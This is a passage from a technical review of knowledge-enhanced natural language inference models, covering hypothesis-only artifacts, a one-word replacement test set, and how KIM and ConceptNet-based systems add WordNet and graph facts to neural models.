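Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most frequent label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On SciTail it scored 66.6%, where always answering neutral gets 60.0%. The margin may be smaller there because nobody wrote SciTail's hypotheses to fit a label.

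Such a classifier can learn commonsense knowledge as well as giveaway words. One of the ten datasets has hypotheses of the form "X was sentient", and the network correctly accepted this for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign". It did so without any inference from a premise. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different kind of bias from giveaway words, and not strictly wrong for language understanding.

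Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones, and decomposable attention scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Both models use the premise, since 70% on the hard pairs is about twice what guessing would give. The gap somewhat exaggerates their dependence on artifacts, because the hard set over-represents pairs whose wording points to the wrong label. For example, it leaves out contradictions that the classifier identified from the word "no", so the remaining hypotheses containing "no" are mostly entailed or neutral.

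A fact that connects the two sentences, such as that tinsel is a decoration, may help little on a pair that a model can already label from the hypothesis alone. SNLI accuracy might therefore barely change even if the knowledge were useful. Accuracy also depends on the implementation. Gururangan and colleagues got 85.8% from ESIM, more than two points below the original figure, and that difference is larger than many reported gains from added knowledge.

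*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that artifacts also occur in inference data written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to training pairs with strong artifacts. Removing this weighting lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 points.

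### Changing one word

Glockner and colleagues observed that adding WordNet to a neural model had raised SNLI accuracy only slightly. They saw three possible reasons: neural methods might be strong enough without such resources, models might learn the same relations implicitly from the large training set, or SNLI might require less knowledge than the older datasets. Results on the ordinary test set can't show which explanation is right, so they built a test set whose answers depend on word relations.

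They took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. A synonym or hypernym was meant to give an entailment, and an antonym or co-hyponym a contradiction. Neutral pairs arose only as a by-product. The replacement words came mostly from websites for learners of English, with some antonyms from WordNet, and fell into 14 categories such as colours, countries and drinks. Every new word had a GloVe vector and appeared in the SNLI training set, from once ("Portugal") to 248,051 times ("man"), so a model could not fail merely because a word was unfamiliar.

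Automatic replacement produces some nonsense, such as "Michael Syria" from "Michael Jordan". Glockner and colleagues dropped a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Three crowd workers then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is ungrammatical or incorrect. If most workers said the sentences did not describe the same event, the pair was labeled a contradiction. Otherwise it was labeled neutral if the hypothesis added information and an entailment if it did not. A pair was removed if even one worker marked the hypothesis as ungrammatical or incorrect.

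This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, so people should find the new test easier.

They tested decomposable attention, ESIM and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which turns each sentence into a single vector without aligning words. They trained each model on SNLI alone, and then on SNLI together with MultiNLI or SciTail. For comparison, they classified the pairs with the WordNet rule described earlier, which needs no training.

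| Model | Training data | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 60.1% |
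| WordNet rule | None | – | 85.8% |
| Always "contradiction" | None | 33.0% | 87.4% |

The last row follows from the number of pairs under each label. It complicates the reading of the whole table, as discussed below.

ESIM lost 22 points between the two tests and decomposable attention lost 33. The rule beat them both, although it does not model sentences. KIM, which adds WordNet relations to ESIM, reached 83.5%. The pretrained language models GPT and BERT also did well on this test, according to *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019).

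Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised the scores by 6 to 14 points, while adding SciTail made little difference or lowered them. Glockner and colleagues attributed this to differences between the datasets. Models also can't learn from SciTail that two words exclude each other, because it has no contradiction label.

*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that six models did poorly when trained on one dataset and tested on another. This happened even between SNLI and MultiNLI, which crowd workers wrote under nearly the same instructions, although BERT did much better than the other models.

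The scores varied enormously by category. These are for the models trained on SNLI alone:

| Category | Pairs | Decomposable attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 95.5% |
| Antonyms from WordNet (sitting, standing) | 706 | 55.1% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 94.5% |
| Numbers (five, seven) | 759 | 53.5% | 75.5% | 53.1% | 98.6% |
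| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 100.0% |
| Drinks (lemonade, beer) | 731 | 52.9% | 63.7% | 52.0% | 94.8% |
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 98.7% |
| Rooms (kitchen, bathroom) | 595 | 59.2% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 89.9% |
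| Materials (stone, glass) | 397 | 65.2% | 89.7% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Vegetables (tomato, potato) | 109 | 43.1% | 31.2% | 37.6% | 86.2% |
| Instruments (harmonica, harp) | 65 | 96.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 70.5% |

In every category except synonyms, the usual label is contradiction. Without the synonyms, ESIM's accuracy drops to about 61% and decomposable attention's to about 46%. Glockner and colleagues doubt that the high synonym scores mean the models recognize synonyms. The models more likely answer entailment because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

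The WordNet rule got only 40.7% on ordinals and 67.7% on instruments, probably because WordNet lacks some of the words or places them too far apart. ESIM did better than the rule on materials and instruments, so it had evidently learned from SNLI's captions some relations that the rule could not find.

### Why the models missed them

Glockner and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that contrasting words have similar vectors, so a model can't tell them apart. They grouped the contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two words' GloVe vectors, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Decomposable attention was right on 46.2% of pairs with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6. Its accuracy fell in each successive group, to 20.2% for similarities above 0.9.

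The other explanation is that a model learns a contrast between two words only from examples of it. For ESIM, they counted how often the two words had occurred in training contradictions, with the first in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time when the pair had never occurred this way, 70.6% when it had occurred one to four times, 91.4% when it had occurred five to nine times, and 98.5% when it had occurred a hundred times or more.

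Most of the improvement thus comes from the first few examples. But Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn vocabulary, since somebody has to write sentences for every pair of words, whereas WordNet can cover a whole category by placing its members under one general term. The early gains also suggest that outside knowledge should help most on word pairs that the training data seldom or never contains.

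Both results are correlations, and each comes from only one of the models. Pairs that occur often in training also tend to belong to familiar categories such as colours, which may be easier for other reasons. Neither explanation covers the gap between the models on countries, where the Residual-Stacked-Encoder scored 66.2% and ESIM 25.4%, although both started from GloVe vectors and adjusted them while training on the same sentences. A model's design apparently affects which contrasts it learns.

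Two other studies from 2018 support the view that training examples matter. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took contradictions from SNLI's training set that contain a pair of antonyms and swapped the two words. For example, a premise with a soccer game at sunset and a hypothesis with a basketball game at sunrise become a soccer game at sunrise and a basketball game at sunset. The pair is still a contradiction because sunset and sunrise exclude each other in either order. ESIM was right on 93% of the altered pairs and decomposable attention on 95%. On pairs where the training data never contained the two words in the new order, accuracy fell to 60% and 50%. Both scores are round numbers, so this group was probably small, but they suggest that the models had learned "sunset, then sunrise" as a contradiction without learning the reverse.

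Swapping a word in the premise with its hypernym in the hypothesis can change the label. A premise that mentions a footbridge entails a hypothesis that mentions a bridge, but a premise that mentions a bridge leaves open whether it is a footbridge. ESIM was right on only 31.5% of the pairs whose label changed, and decomposable attention on 50.9%. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found that the models often kept their earlier answer or gave the label that the two words usually had in training.

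Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, did something similar for MultiNLI. They replaced an adjective or noun in a sentence with its WordNet antonym and labelled the new sentence a contradiction of the original, which people confirmed for 86% of a sample. The best of six models labelled 36.4% of the examples correctly. All six turn each sentence into a vector separately, so the figure does not directly apply to ESIM. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right, 89.8% had appeared in training contradictions, compared with 57.2% of those that both got wrong. An example in the training data therefore often helped but did not guarantee a correct answer.

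A third possibility is that these models answer entailment when two sentences look alike. Naik and colleagues found that wrongly answering entailment accounted for about 87% of all errors on their antonym test. SNLI would teach this habit, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The sentences in each pair of Glockner and colleagues' test also look alike, differing by only one word.

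Sanchez Carmona and colleagues tested the same antonyms in the original sentences, which also differ in other words, and in sentences that differ only in the antonym. ESIM scored 93% on the altered pairs in both cases. On the unseen pairs, it scored 60% with the original sentences and 57.5% with the others. For antonyms, word overlap between the sentences seems to have mattered less than whether the pair had appeared in the training data.

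Some of these failures need no new facts to repair. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, gave models rules about the labels themselves, such as that contradiction holds in both directions. For two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, they penalized the model by

$$\left[\,p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_1, s_2) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_2, s_1)\,\right]_+$$

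where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. During training, a search procedure looked for plausible sentences that broke the rules badly, and the model learned to avoid the violations. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI did not reliably improve, but on test sets made of such adversarial examples it rose by up to 79.6% in relative terms. A model trained this way could learn "sunrise, then sunset" from "sunset, then sunrise", but it would still need to get the first contrast from somewhere.

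### What the one-word test can support

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Always answering contradiction would score 87.4%, higher than any of the neural models or the WordNet rule. The models had trained on balanced data and could not exploit this imbalance, so their low scores do reveal missed contrasts. But the overall score mostly measures how readily a model answers contradiction when one word differs. A method that made a model more likely to give that answer would raise the score even if the method relied on wrong facts. Glockner and colleagues recognized the imbalance and recommended using their test only alongside the original, and never for training.

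The labels also depend on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, "tomato" and "potato" would not exclude each other. The workers who checked the pairs agreed less about contradictions than about entailments (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61 against 0.90), although the uneven mix of labels may have lowered the figure for contradictions. The convention can work outside photo captions, since Williams and colleagues found that MultiNLI's annotators agreed about as well as SNLI's after pilot rounds had settled the instructions. On text that doesn't follow the convention, a model that had learned these contrasts from WordNet would often be wrong to label a pair a contradiction.

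Schmitt and Schütze (2019), in *SherLIiC*, raised two further objections. WordNet's hierarchy suits nouns better than verbs, whose meaning depends more on context, and a test that consists mostly of contradictions reveals little about entailment. Their own test has 3,985 candidate inferences between verb phrases. A third are valid, for example that somebody who claims a place wants it. They chose pairs of phrases that tend to hold for the same people, places and organizations, so that relatedness alone would not identify the valid inferences.

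ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, got an F-measure of 0.531 on entailment, compared with 0.499 for answering yes every time and 0.559 for comparing word vectors. The weakness therefore extends to entailments between verbs, although the test may have put ESIM at a disadvantage, because it used short statements about named entities and ESIM had trained on ordinary sentences.

Glockner and colleagues' test examines whether a model can tell that two words of the same kind exclude each other, or that one word can stand for another. Later papers often cite it as evidence for a broader claim, that neural models lack commonsense knowledge in general. The phrase "lexical and world knowledge" in the paper's abstract invites this reading. But the test has no examples like the racing driver who leaps from a burning car, where a reader has to know why people leave burning cars.

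Naik and colleagues examined 100 errors that a strong model made on MultiNLI's matched pairs and attributed 12% to missing real-world knowledge and 5% to antonyms. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%, and for 26% they found no clear cause. In one of the knowledge errors, the model answered neutral when the premise was "It was still night" and the hypothesis was that the sun hadn't risen and the moon was shining. They wrote tests for overlap, negation and antonyms, but left out real-world knowledge because they saw no easy way to produce a large set of such pairs without people writing them. Word relations are much easier to test, since WordNet can supply both the replacement words and the expected labels.

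## 2017–2018: adding WordNet relations to a neural model

By 2016 the leading systems on SNLI had dropped WordNet. A year later Chen and colleagues added it to their own model, ESIM, to make the Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM). They kept ESIM's word vectors, layer sizes and training settings, so apart from chance, any difference in accuracy between the two models should come from the parts they added.

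### Five numbers for a pair of words

For every pair of a hypothesis word and a premise word, KIM looks up both words in WordNet and fills in a vector of five numbers, one for each relation. A conference poster by Chen and colleagues lists the relations in the order synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym, co-hyponym.

| Number | Value for the pair (first word, second word) | Example | Pairs in WordNet |
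|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 1 if the words share a synset, WordNet's entry for a single meaning | (felicitous, good): 1 | 237,937 |
| Antonym | 1 if they are antonyms | (wet, dry): 1 | 6,617 |
| Hypernym | 1 − n/8 if the second word is the more general one, n links up the hierarchy | (dog, canid): 0.875 | 753,086 |
| Hyponym | 1 − n/8 if the second word is the more specific one | (canid, dog): 0.875 | 753,086 |
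| Co-hyponym | 1 if they have the same hypernym but share no synset | (dog, wolf): 1 | 3,674,700 |

The hypernym score falls by 1/8 with each link between the two words and reaches zero at eight links. "Carnivore" is two links above "dog", so that pair gets 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Most word pairs have no relation in WordNet, so their vector is all zeros.

About two thirds of the listed pairs are co-hyponyms, and only about one in 800 are antonyms, so KIM mostly receives the relation that is the least reliable sign of contradiction. Chen and colleagues first tried a standard measure of distance in WordNet, which did not help on the development pairs. They added co-hyponyms instead, which helped consistently.

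The vector contains no label, so KIM still has to learn from the training pairs that a 1 in the fifth position usually goes with contradiction.

### Where the numbers enter ESIM

Let $\bar{b}_i$ be ESIM's vector for the hypothesis's $i$-th word, $\bar{a}_j$ its vector for the premise's $j$-th word, and $r_{ij}$ the five numbers for this pair. To ESIM's alignment score, the product of the two vectors, KIM adds a bonus for related words:

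$$e_{ij} = \bar{b}_i^{T}\,\bar{a}_j + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r_{ij})$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(r_{ij})$ is 1 if any of the five numbers is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose the fixed weight $\lambda$ by trying nine values between 0.1 and 50 on the development pairs. Synonyms and antonyms get the same bonus, which makes sense at this stage because the model should compare the two words in either case.

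The type of relation matters in the comparison step. As before, the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the scores, and $\tilde{a}_i$ is the weighted average of the premise's word vectors. KIM extends ESIM's four-part comparison with a fifth part:

$$m_i = G\Big(\Big[\bar{b}_i ;\ \tilde{a}_i ;\ \bar{b}_i - \tilde{a}_i ;\ \bar{b}_i \odot \tilde{a}_i ;\ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij}\Big]\Big)$$

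The new part is the average of the five-number vectors, weighted by the same attention weights. $G$ is a small network that shortens the combined vector. A shortcut also passes the averaged relation numbers around $G$ to the next layer unchanged.

Finally, KIM uses the relations to decide which words count most towards the label. It keeps ESIM's average and maximum of the second LSTM's outputs and adds a weighted average. If $u_i$ is the output for the $i$-th hypothesis word, then

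$$b^{w} = \sum_i \frac{\exp\big(H(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} r_{ij})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(H(\sum_j \alpha_{kj} r_{kj})\big)}\; u_i$$

where $H$ is another small network that turns the five averaged numbers into a single score. A hypothesis word with a telling relation to the premise can therefore outweigh words such as "in" or "a". KIM does all of this in the other direction too, with the premise's words looking at the hypothesis.

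### Wheat and corn, with numbers

One example pairs a lady standing in a wheat field with a person standing in a corn field. Wheat and corn are both kinds of cereal in WordNet, so the vector for ("corn", "wheat") is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

Suppose, as an invented example, that ESIM's own alignment scores for "corn" are 2 with "wheat", 1.5 with "field" and 0 with each of the other five premise words, and that "wheat" is the only premise word WordNet relates to "corn". The weight on "wheat" is then $e^{2+\lambda} / (e^{2+\lambda} + e^{1.5} + 5)$.

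| λ | Score for "corn" and "wheat" | Attention weight on "wheat" | Relation numbers passed to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 2.0 | 0.44 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.44) |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.49 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.49) |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.85 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.85) |
| 20 | 22.0 | 1.00 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.00) |

Because the bonus is in the exponent, it multiplies the pair's unnormalized weight by $e^{\lambda}$, which is about 1.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and about 485 million when $\lambda$ is 20. At 0.2, WordNet slightly changes an alignment that the word vectors have mostly determined. At 20, WordNet determines the alignment wherever a relation exists, and the word vectors matter only for choosing between several related words.

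The first row shows that the comparison step receives the relation even without a bonus, as long as the word vectors align "corn" with "wheat" reasonably well, which they usually will.

The sentence pair also contains a sign of entailment, because "person" is more general than "lady". If three WordNet links separate the two words, the vector for ("person", "lady") is (0, 0, 0, 0.625, 0). KIM has to learn that one pair of mutually exclusive words outweighs any number of matching pairs.

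SNLI's test set includes a version of this example with "An African person" in the wheat field. ESIM predicted entailment, while KIM correctly predicted contradiction. KIM was also right where ESIM was wrong on a pair whose premise has a girl flipping an omelet and whose hypothesis has her cooking pancakes. WordNet helped with entailments as well. For a premise about boys swimming with boogie boards and a hypothesis about boys swimming with their floats, ESIM predicted contradiction and KIM correctly predicted entailment.

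### Results on the benchmarks and the one-word test

| Test set | ESIM | KIM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 76.8% | 77.2% | 0.4 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 75.8% | 76.4% | 0.6 |
| Glockner and colleagues' one-word test | 65.6% | 83.5% | 17.9 |

On SNLI the gain is about 60 of the 10,000 test pairs. Chen and colleagues report that it is statistically significant at the 99% level in a one-tailed paired t-test. This test accounts for chance in the selection of test pairs, but not for chance differences between training runs of the same model.

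Others did not always reproduce KIM's gain over ESIM. In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) ran the published code of both models with its default settings and reported accuracy for each label. Those figures work out to an overall accuracy of about 84.9% for ESIM and 84.1% for KIM on what seems to be SNLI's test set. Gajbhiye and colleagues later counted KIM among the models that need considerable architectural changes for marginal gains.

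The MultiNLI gains are also hard to trace to WordNet. Chen and colleagues broke them down using about 500 annotated development pairs from each half of the dataset. They singled out the antonym pairs in the mismatched half, where accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. Those round figures suggest a group of about 20 pairs, so the improvement may be just one more correct pair. In the matched half, accuracy on antonyms did not change, and accuracy on paraphrases fell from 84% to 72%.

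On the one-word test, where each hypothesis replaces a single word of a training premise, KIM's gain over ESIM is far too large to be due to chance. KIM was more accurate in 13 of the 14 categories. Accuracy rose from 25.4% with ESIM to 70.8% with KIM on countries, from 31.2% to 79.8% on vegetables, from 35.9% to 73.5% on nationalities and from 63.7% to 96.6% on drinks.

One exception was synonyms, where accuracy fell from 99.7% to 92.1%. KIM had probably become less likely to predict entailment just because two sentences look alike. That helps on contradictions but can cause errors on synonyms that WordNet doesn't list as such.

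Some results suggest that KIM does not simply apply what is in WordNet. In one category, the test's replacement words are antonyms taken from WordNet, so KIM should have had the relevant fact for nearly every pair. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 78.8%, while Glockner and colleagues' WordNet rule scored 94.5%. On planets, KIM's accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 5.0%, although the rule got all of them right. One plausible reason is that WordNet treats Mars and Venus as instances of a planet, and KIM's five numbers leave out relations between instances. But countries are also instances in WordNet, and KIM gained 45 points on them, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

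### With less training data, WordNet helps more

If ESIM learns most word relations from SNLI's half a million training pairs, WordNet should be worth more when the pairs are few. Chen and colleagues trained the models on random samples of 0.8%, 4% and 20% of the training set, and on all of it. They also added the relations at one place at a time. These are the accuracies with 0.8%, about 4,000 pairs:

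| Where the relations enter | Accuracy | Gain over ESIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ESIM) | 62.4% | – |
| Alignment only | 66.6% | 4.2 |
| Comparison only | 70.3% | 7.9 |
| Pooling only | 63.4% | 1.0 |
| All three | 72.6% | 10.2 |

The alignment bonus depends only on whether two words are related, so marking word pairs as related was enough to gain 4.2 points. The comparison step, which also receives the relation type, gained almost twice as much. This is some evidence that the type of relation matters, though the two steps are also at different places in the network.

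With 4% of the training data or more, only the comparison step still brought a significant gain. The best value of $\lambda$ fell from 20 with the smallest sample to 2, then 1, and then 0.2 with the full set. With little data, ESIM's vectors align words poorly, and a heavy bonus makes up for this. With half a million pairs, the network learns to align words by itself, and a heavy bonus would mostly override good alignments.

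Chen and colleagues also deleted a random share of the WordNet relations, and accuracy rose with the share they kept. With the smallest training sample, the large gain came once KIM had more than half of the relations. Like the RTE ablations, this experiment had no shuffled control, so it does not show whether the relations have to be correct.

### Additions that brought nothing

Chen and colleagues tried ten more WordNet relations, including verb entailment, instances of a class, and parts and members of a whole, but accuracy on the development pairs did not improve. It also did not improve when they replaced the fixed bonus $\lambda$ with a two-layer network that could learn a different bonus for each type of relation.

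They also tried TransE, a knowledge graph embedding in which the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the tail's vector. The relation between any two words is then roughly the tail's vector minus the head's. Adding these relation vectors to the five numbers did not raise accuracy on the development or test pairs.

Their explanation is that TransE is not built for inference. No triple links wheat and corn directly. Each is linked to cereal, and only combining the two links shows that they are alternatives. The co-hyponym number encodes that fact directly. In KIM, choosing and preparing a few relevant facts worked better than supplying a general summary of the whole graph.

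### How KIM did on other tests

Wang and colleagues also trained ESIM and KIM on MultiNLI and ran them on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues. On antonyms, ESIM scored 16.9% and KIM 83.2%. This comparison favours KIM, however, because the test's antonyms come from WordNet, so KIM received the relation that determined the label as an input. On the other stress tests, which do not depend on word relations, KIM's scores were a few points above or below ESIM's.

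Hypernyms cause a different problem, because what they imply depends on the rest of the sentence. "He listens to rock" entails "he listens to music", but "he hardly ever listens to music" entails "he hardly ever listens to rock". Words such as "hardly", "not" and "few" reverse the direction of entailment, but KIM's five numbers for a pair of words don't change when such a word is present.

In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built a monotonicity test of 5,382 sentence pairs. On upward inferences, where entailment runs in its usual direction, KIM scored 78.8% and ESIM 71.1%. On downward inferences, where the direction reverses, KIM scored 30.3% and ESIM 45.2%. Always choosing the more common of the two labels would have scored about 65% on upward inferences and 63% on downward ones.

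Misapplied WordNet facts are not the main cause of KIM's low score on downward inferences. Only 477 of the 3,270 downward pairs need a word relation, and most of the others just add a detail, as in "I never had a girlfriend taller than me before". Among the models Yanaka and colleagues tested, those better at upward inferences were worse at downward ones. Any method that strengthens a model's tendency to label a more general hypothesis as entailed will probably also make it worse at downward inferences, even if the method's facts are right.

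*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* concludes that outside knowledge did not help models generalize. When the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, KIM scored higher than ESIM in all five comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, but both lost about 26 points on average from the change of dataset. When they were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together and tested on SNLI, KIM scored 86.2% and ESIM 87.5%.

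| Test | Training data | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (Wang and colleagues) | MultiNLI | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Negation (Wang and colleagues) | MultiNLI | 45.2% | 51.4% |
| Word overlap (Wang and colleagues) | MultiNLI | 57.4% | 54.2% |
| Upward inferences (Yanaka and colleagues) | SNLI | 71.1% | 78.8% |
| Downward inferences (Yanaka and colleagues) | SNLI | 45.2% | 30.3% |
| MultiNLI development pairs | SNLI | 59.2% | 61.7% |
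| SNLI test pairs | MultiNLI | 66.4% | 68.5% |

### Facts as training examples, as sentences, or from raw text

KIM builds the facts into ESIM's internal steps, whereas *AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) leaves the model unchanged and uses the resources to generate additional training pairs. It replaces a word in a sentence using WordNet or PPDB (a large collection of paraphrases), then labels the result entailment if the new word is a synonym or hypernym and contradiction if it is an antonym. It can also chain labels. If a man playing soccer entails a man playing a game, and that entails a person playing a game, then the first entails the last. Another rule inserts "not" to produce contradictions, and others come from SICK, a small inference dataset.

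The program replaces words regardless of context. In one case, it changed "catches some air" to "catches some atmosphere" in a sentence about a dirt bike rider, and labelled this an entailment.

With 1% of SNLI's training data, the rule-made examples raised the accuracy of decomposable attention from 57.7% to 60.5%. With all of the data, accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.4%. On SciTail, which has far fewer training pairs, the examples raised accuracy by 4.7 points with the full training set. But with a tenth of SciTail, examples from the "not" rule alone, which uses no knowledge resource, raised accuracy by 8.2 points, while WordNet's examples alone raised it by 3.8. Kang and colleagues think the negated sentences stopped the model from relying on shared words. They also tested retrofitting, which moves the vectors of related words closer together before training. This lowered accuracy in most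 cases and helped only with very small samples of SciTail.

Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer (2017), in *Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems*, used ConceptNet and wrote its triples out as short sentences, such as "Abdication is a resignation". For each pair they retrieved up to 20 triples that link a word in one sentence to a word in the other. A recurrent network reads the premise, then the hypothesis, then the facts, and after each it updates the vector of every word $w$ that it has met:

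$$e_w^{\text{new}} = g_w \odot e_w^{\text{old}} + (1 - g_w) \odot \hat{e}_w$$

Here $\hat{e}_w$ represents the information the network has just processed about the word, and the learned gate $g_w$ sets how much of the old vector to keep. ESIM or any other model then uses the updated vectors.

This design allows a control that KIM lacks, because the network can update the vectors from the two sentences alone, without any facts. These are ESIM's accuracies on the development pairs:

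| | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Vectors updated from the two sentences | 88.0% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Vectors updated from the sentences and ConceptNet facts | 87.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

On MultiNLI, at least half of the gain came before the model was given any facts, and on SNLI the facts did not help. Weissenborn and colleagues trained each model three times and reported the best run. The runs differed by up to one point, so it is uncertain how much of the gain is due to ConceptNet.

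The model did use the facts, though. When Weissenborn and colleagues swapped the words "synonym" and "antonym" in the facts at test time, accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs with such a fact fell by about 10%. Withholding all facts at test time lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.7 to 3.9 points, several times what the facts had added. The model must therefore have come to depend on them for things it would otherwise have learned from the training pairs.

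The models on the one-word test had lacked information about how words relate, which can come from ordinary text as well as from WordNet. *pair2vec* (2018) describes vectors for pairs of words, learned from the contexts in which the two words appear together. With models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, ESIM scored 77.0% on the test, KIM 87.7%, and ESIM with these vectors 92.9%.

### Why the benchmark hardly moved

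KIM's score on the one-word test makes it unlikely that the model failed to use WordNet. Glockner and colleagues had raised a better explanation, that SNLI's test set rarely requires the knowledge WordNet provides.

If KIM improves only on SNLI pairs that resemble the one-word test, and by the same 17.9 points, its 0.6-point gain means that such pairs make up about 3% of SNLI's test set. The share could be larger, because KIM may also do worse on some pairs, as it did on synonyms.

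A low share is plausible given how the two tests were built. SNLI's test pairs come from the same captions and the same crowd workers as its training pairs, so ESIM can learn most of the contrasts that matter in the test from the training data. Some hypotheses also give away the label. In the one-word test, the label depends on a single replacement, and many of the replacements are rare in training.

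Part of the 17.9 points may come from the test's large share of contradictions rather than from KIM's knowledge, if KIM predicts contradiction more often than ESIM does. It does not seem to do so in general, because in Wang and colleagues' rerun it was slightly less accurate than ESIM on the contradictions in the ordinary test. But it could still do so when two sentences are nearly identical.

MultiNLI leaves just as little room for improvement. Naik and colleagues attributed 5% of a strong model's errors on it to antonyms. ESIM gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, so if antonyms cause a similar share of its errors, correcting all of those would raise its accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

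## 2018–2020: adding ConceptNet triples and subgraphs

KIM's five numbers per word pair cover only lexical relations from WordNet. They can encode that wheat and corn are both cereals, but not that people use pianos to make music or that horses spend much of their time outdoors. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to give inference models a wider range of facts, mostly from ConceptNet. They also wanted a component that fit any base model, since Chen and colleagues had built KIM's additions into ESIM.

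Four systems from these years differ mainly in which facts they select and how they encode them. ConSeqNet uses graph-based vectors for the concepts that the two sentences mention (Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain*). KES adds neighbouring concepts from the graph (Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues, 2019, *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*). KGNLI searches for paths between pairs of words (Wang, Li and Zeng, 2020, *Knowledge-Enhanced Natural Language Inference Based on Knowledge Graphs*). BiCAM, which Gajbhiye and colleagues illustrate with the tinsel example, retrieves individual triples.

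### From two sentences to a set of facts

All four use the same basic procedure. The program first matches words or phrases in the sentences to concepts in the graph, often by taking the longest phrase that has an entry. It then retrieves facts about those concepts and filters out some of them. An encoder turns the remaining facts into a fixed-length vector. Finally, the program combines this vector with the base model's representation of the two sentences, and a classifier predicts the label.

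| | ConSeqNet | KES | KGNLI | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | ConceptNet | ConceptNet | Concept Graph | ConceptNet or Aristo Tuple |
| Words matched | All words and phrases with an entry | All words and phrases with an entry | Subjects, verbs and objects | All except function words |
| What it retrieves | The matched concepts themselves | Matched concepts and selected neighbours | Paths between matched concepts | Triples joining two matched words |
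| Encoder | Recurrent network over concepts | Graph convolutional network | Recurrent network over each path | Convolution over each triple |
| Fusion | Vectors side by side | Vectors side by side | Side by side, plus their product | Bilinear pooling |

Filtering matters because common words have so many neighbours. In ConceptNet, "girl" alone links directly to more than 1,000 concepts. Weissenborn and colleagues, who had written ConceptNet triples out as sentences in 2017, kept only triples linking the premise to the hypothesis and ranked them by

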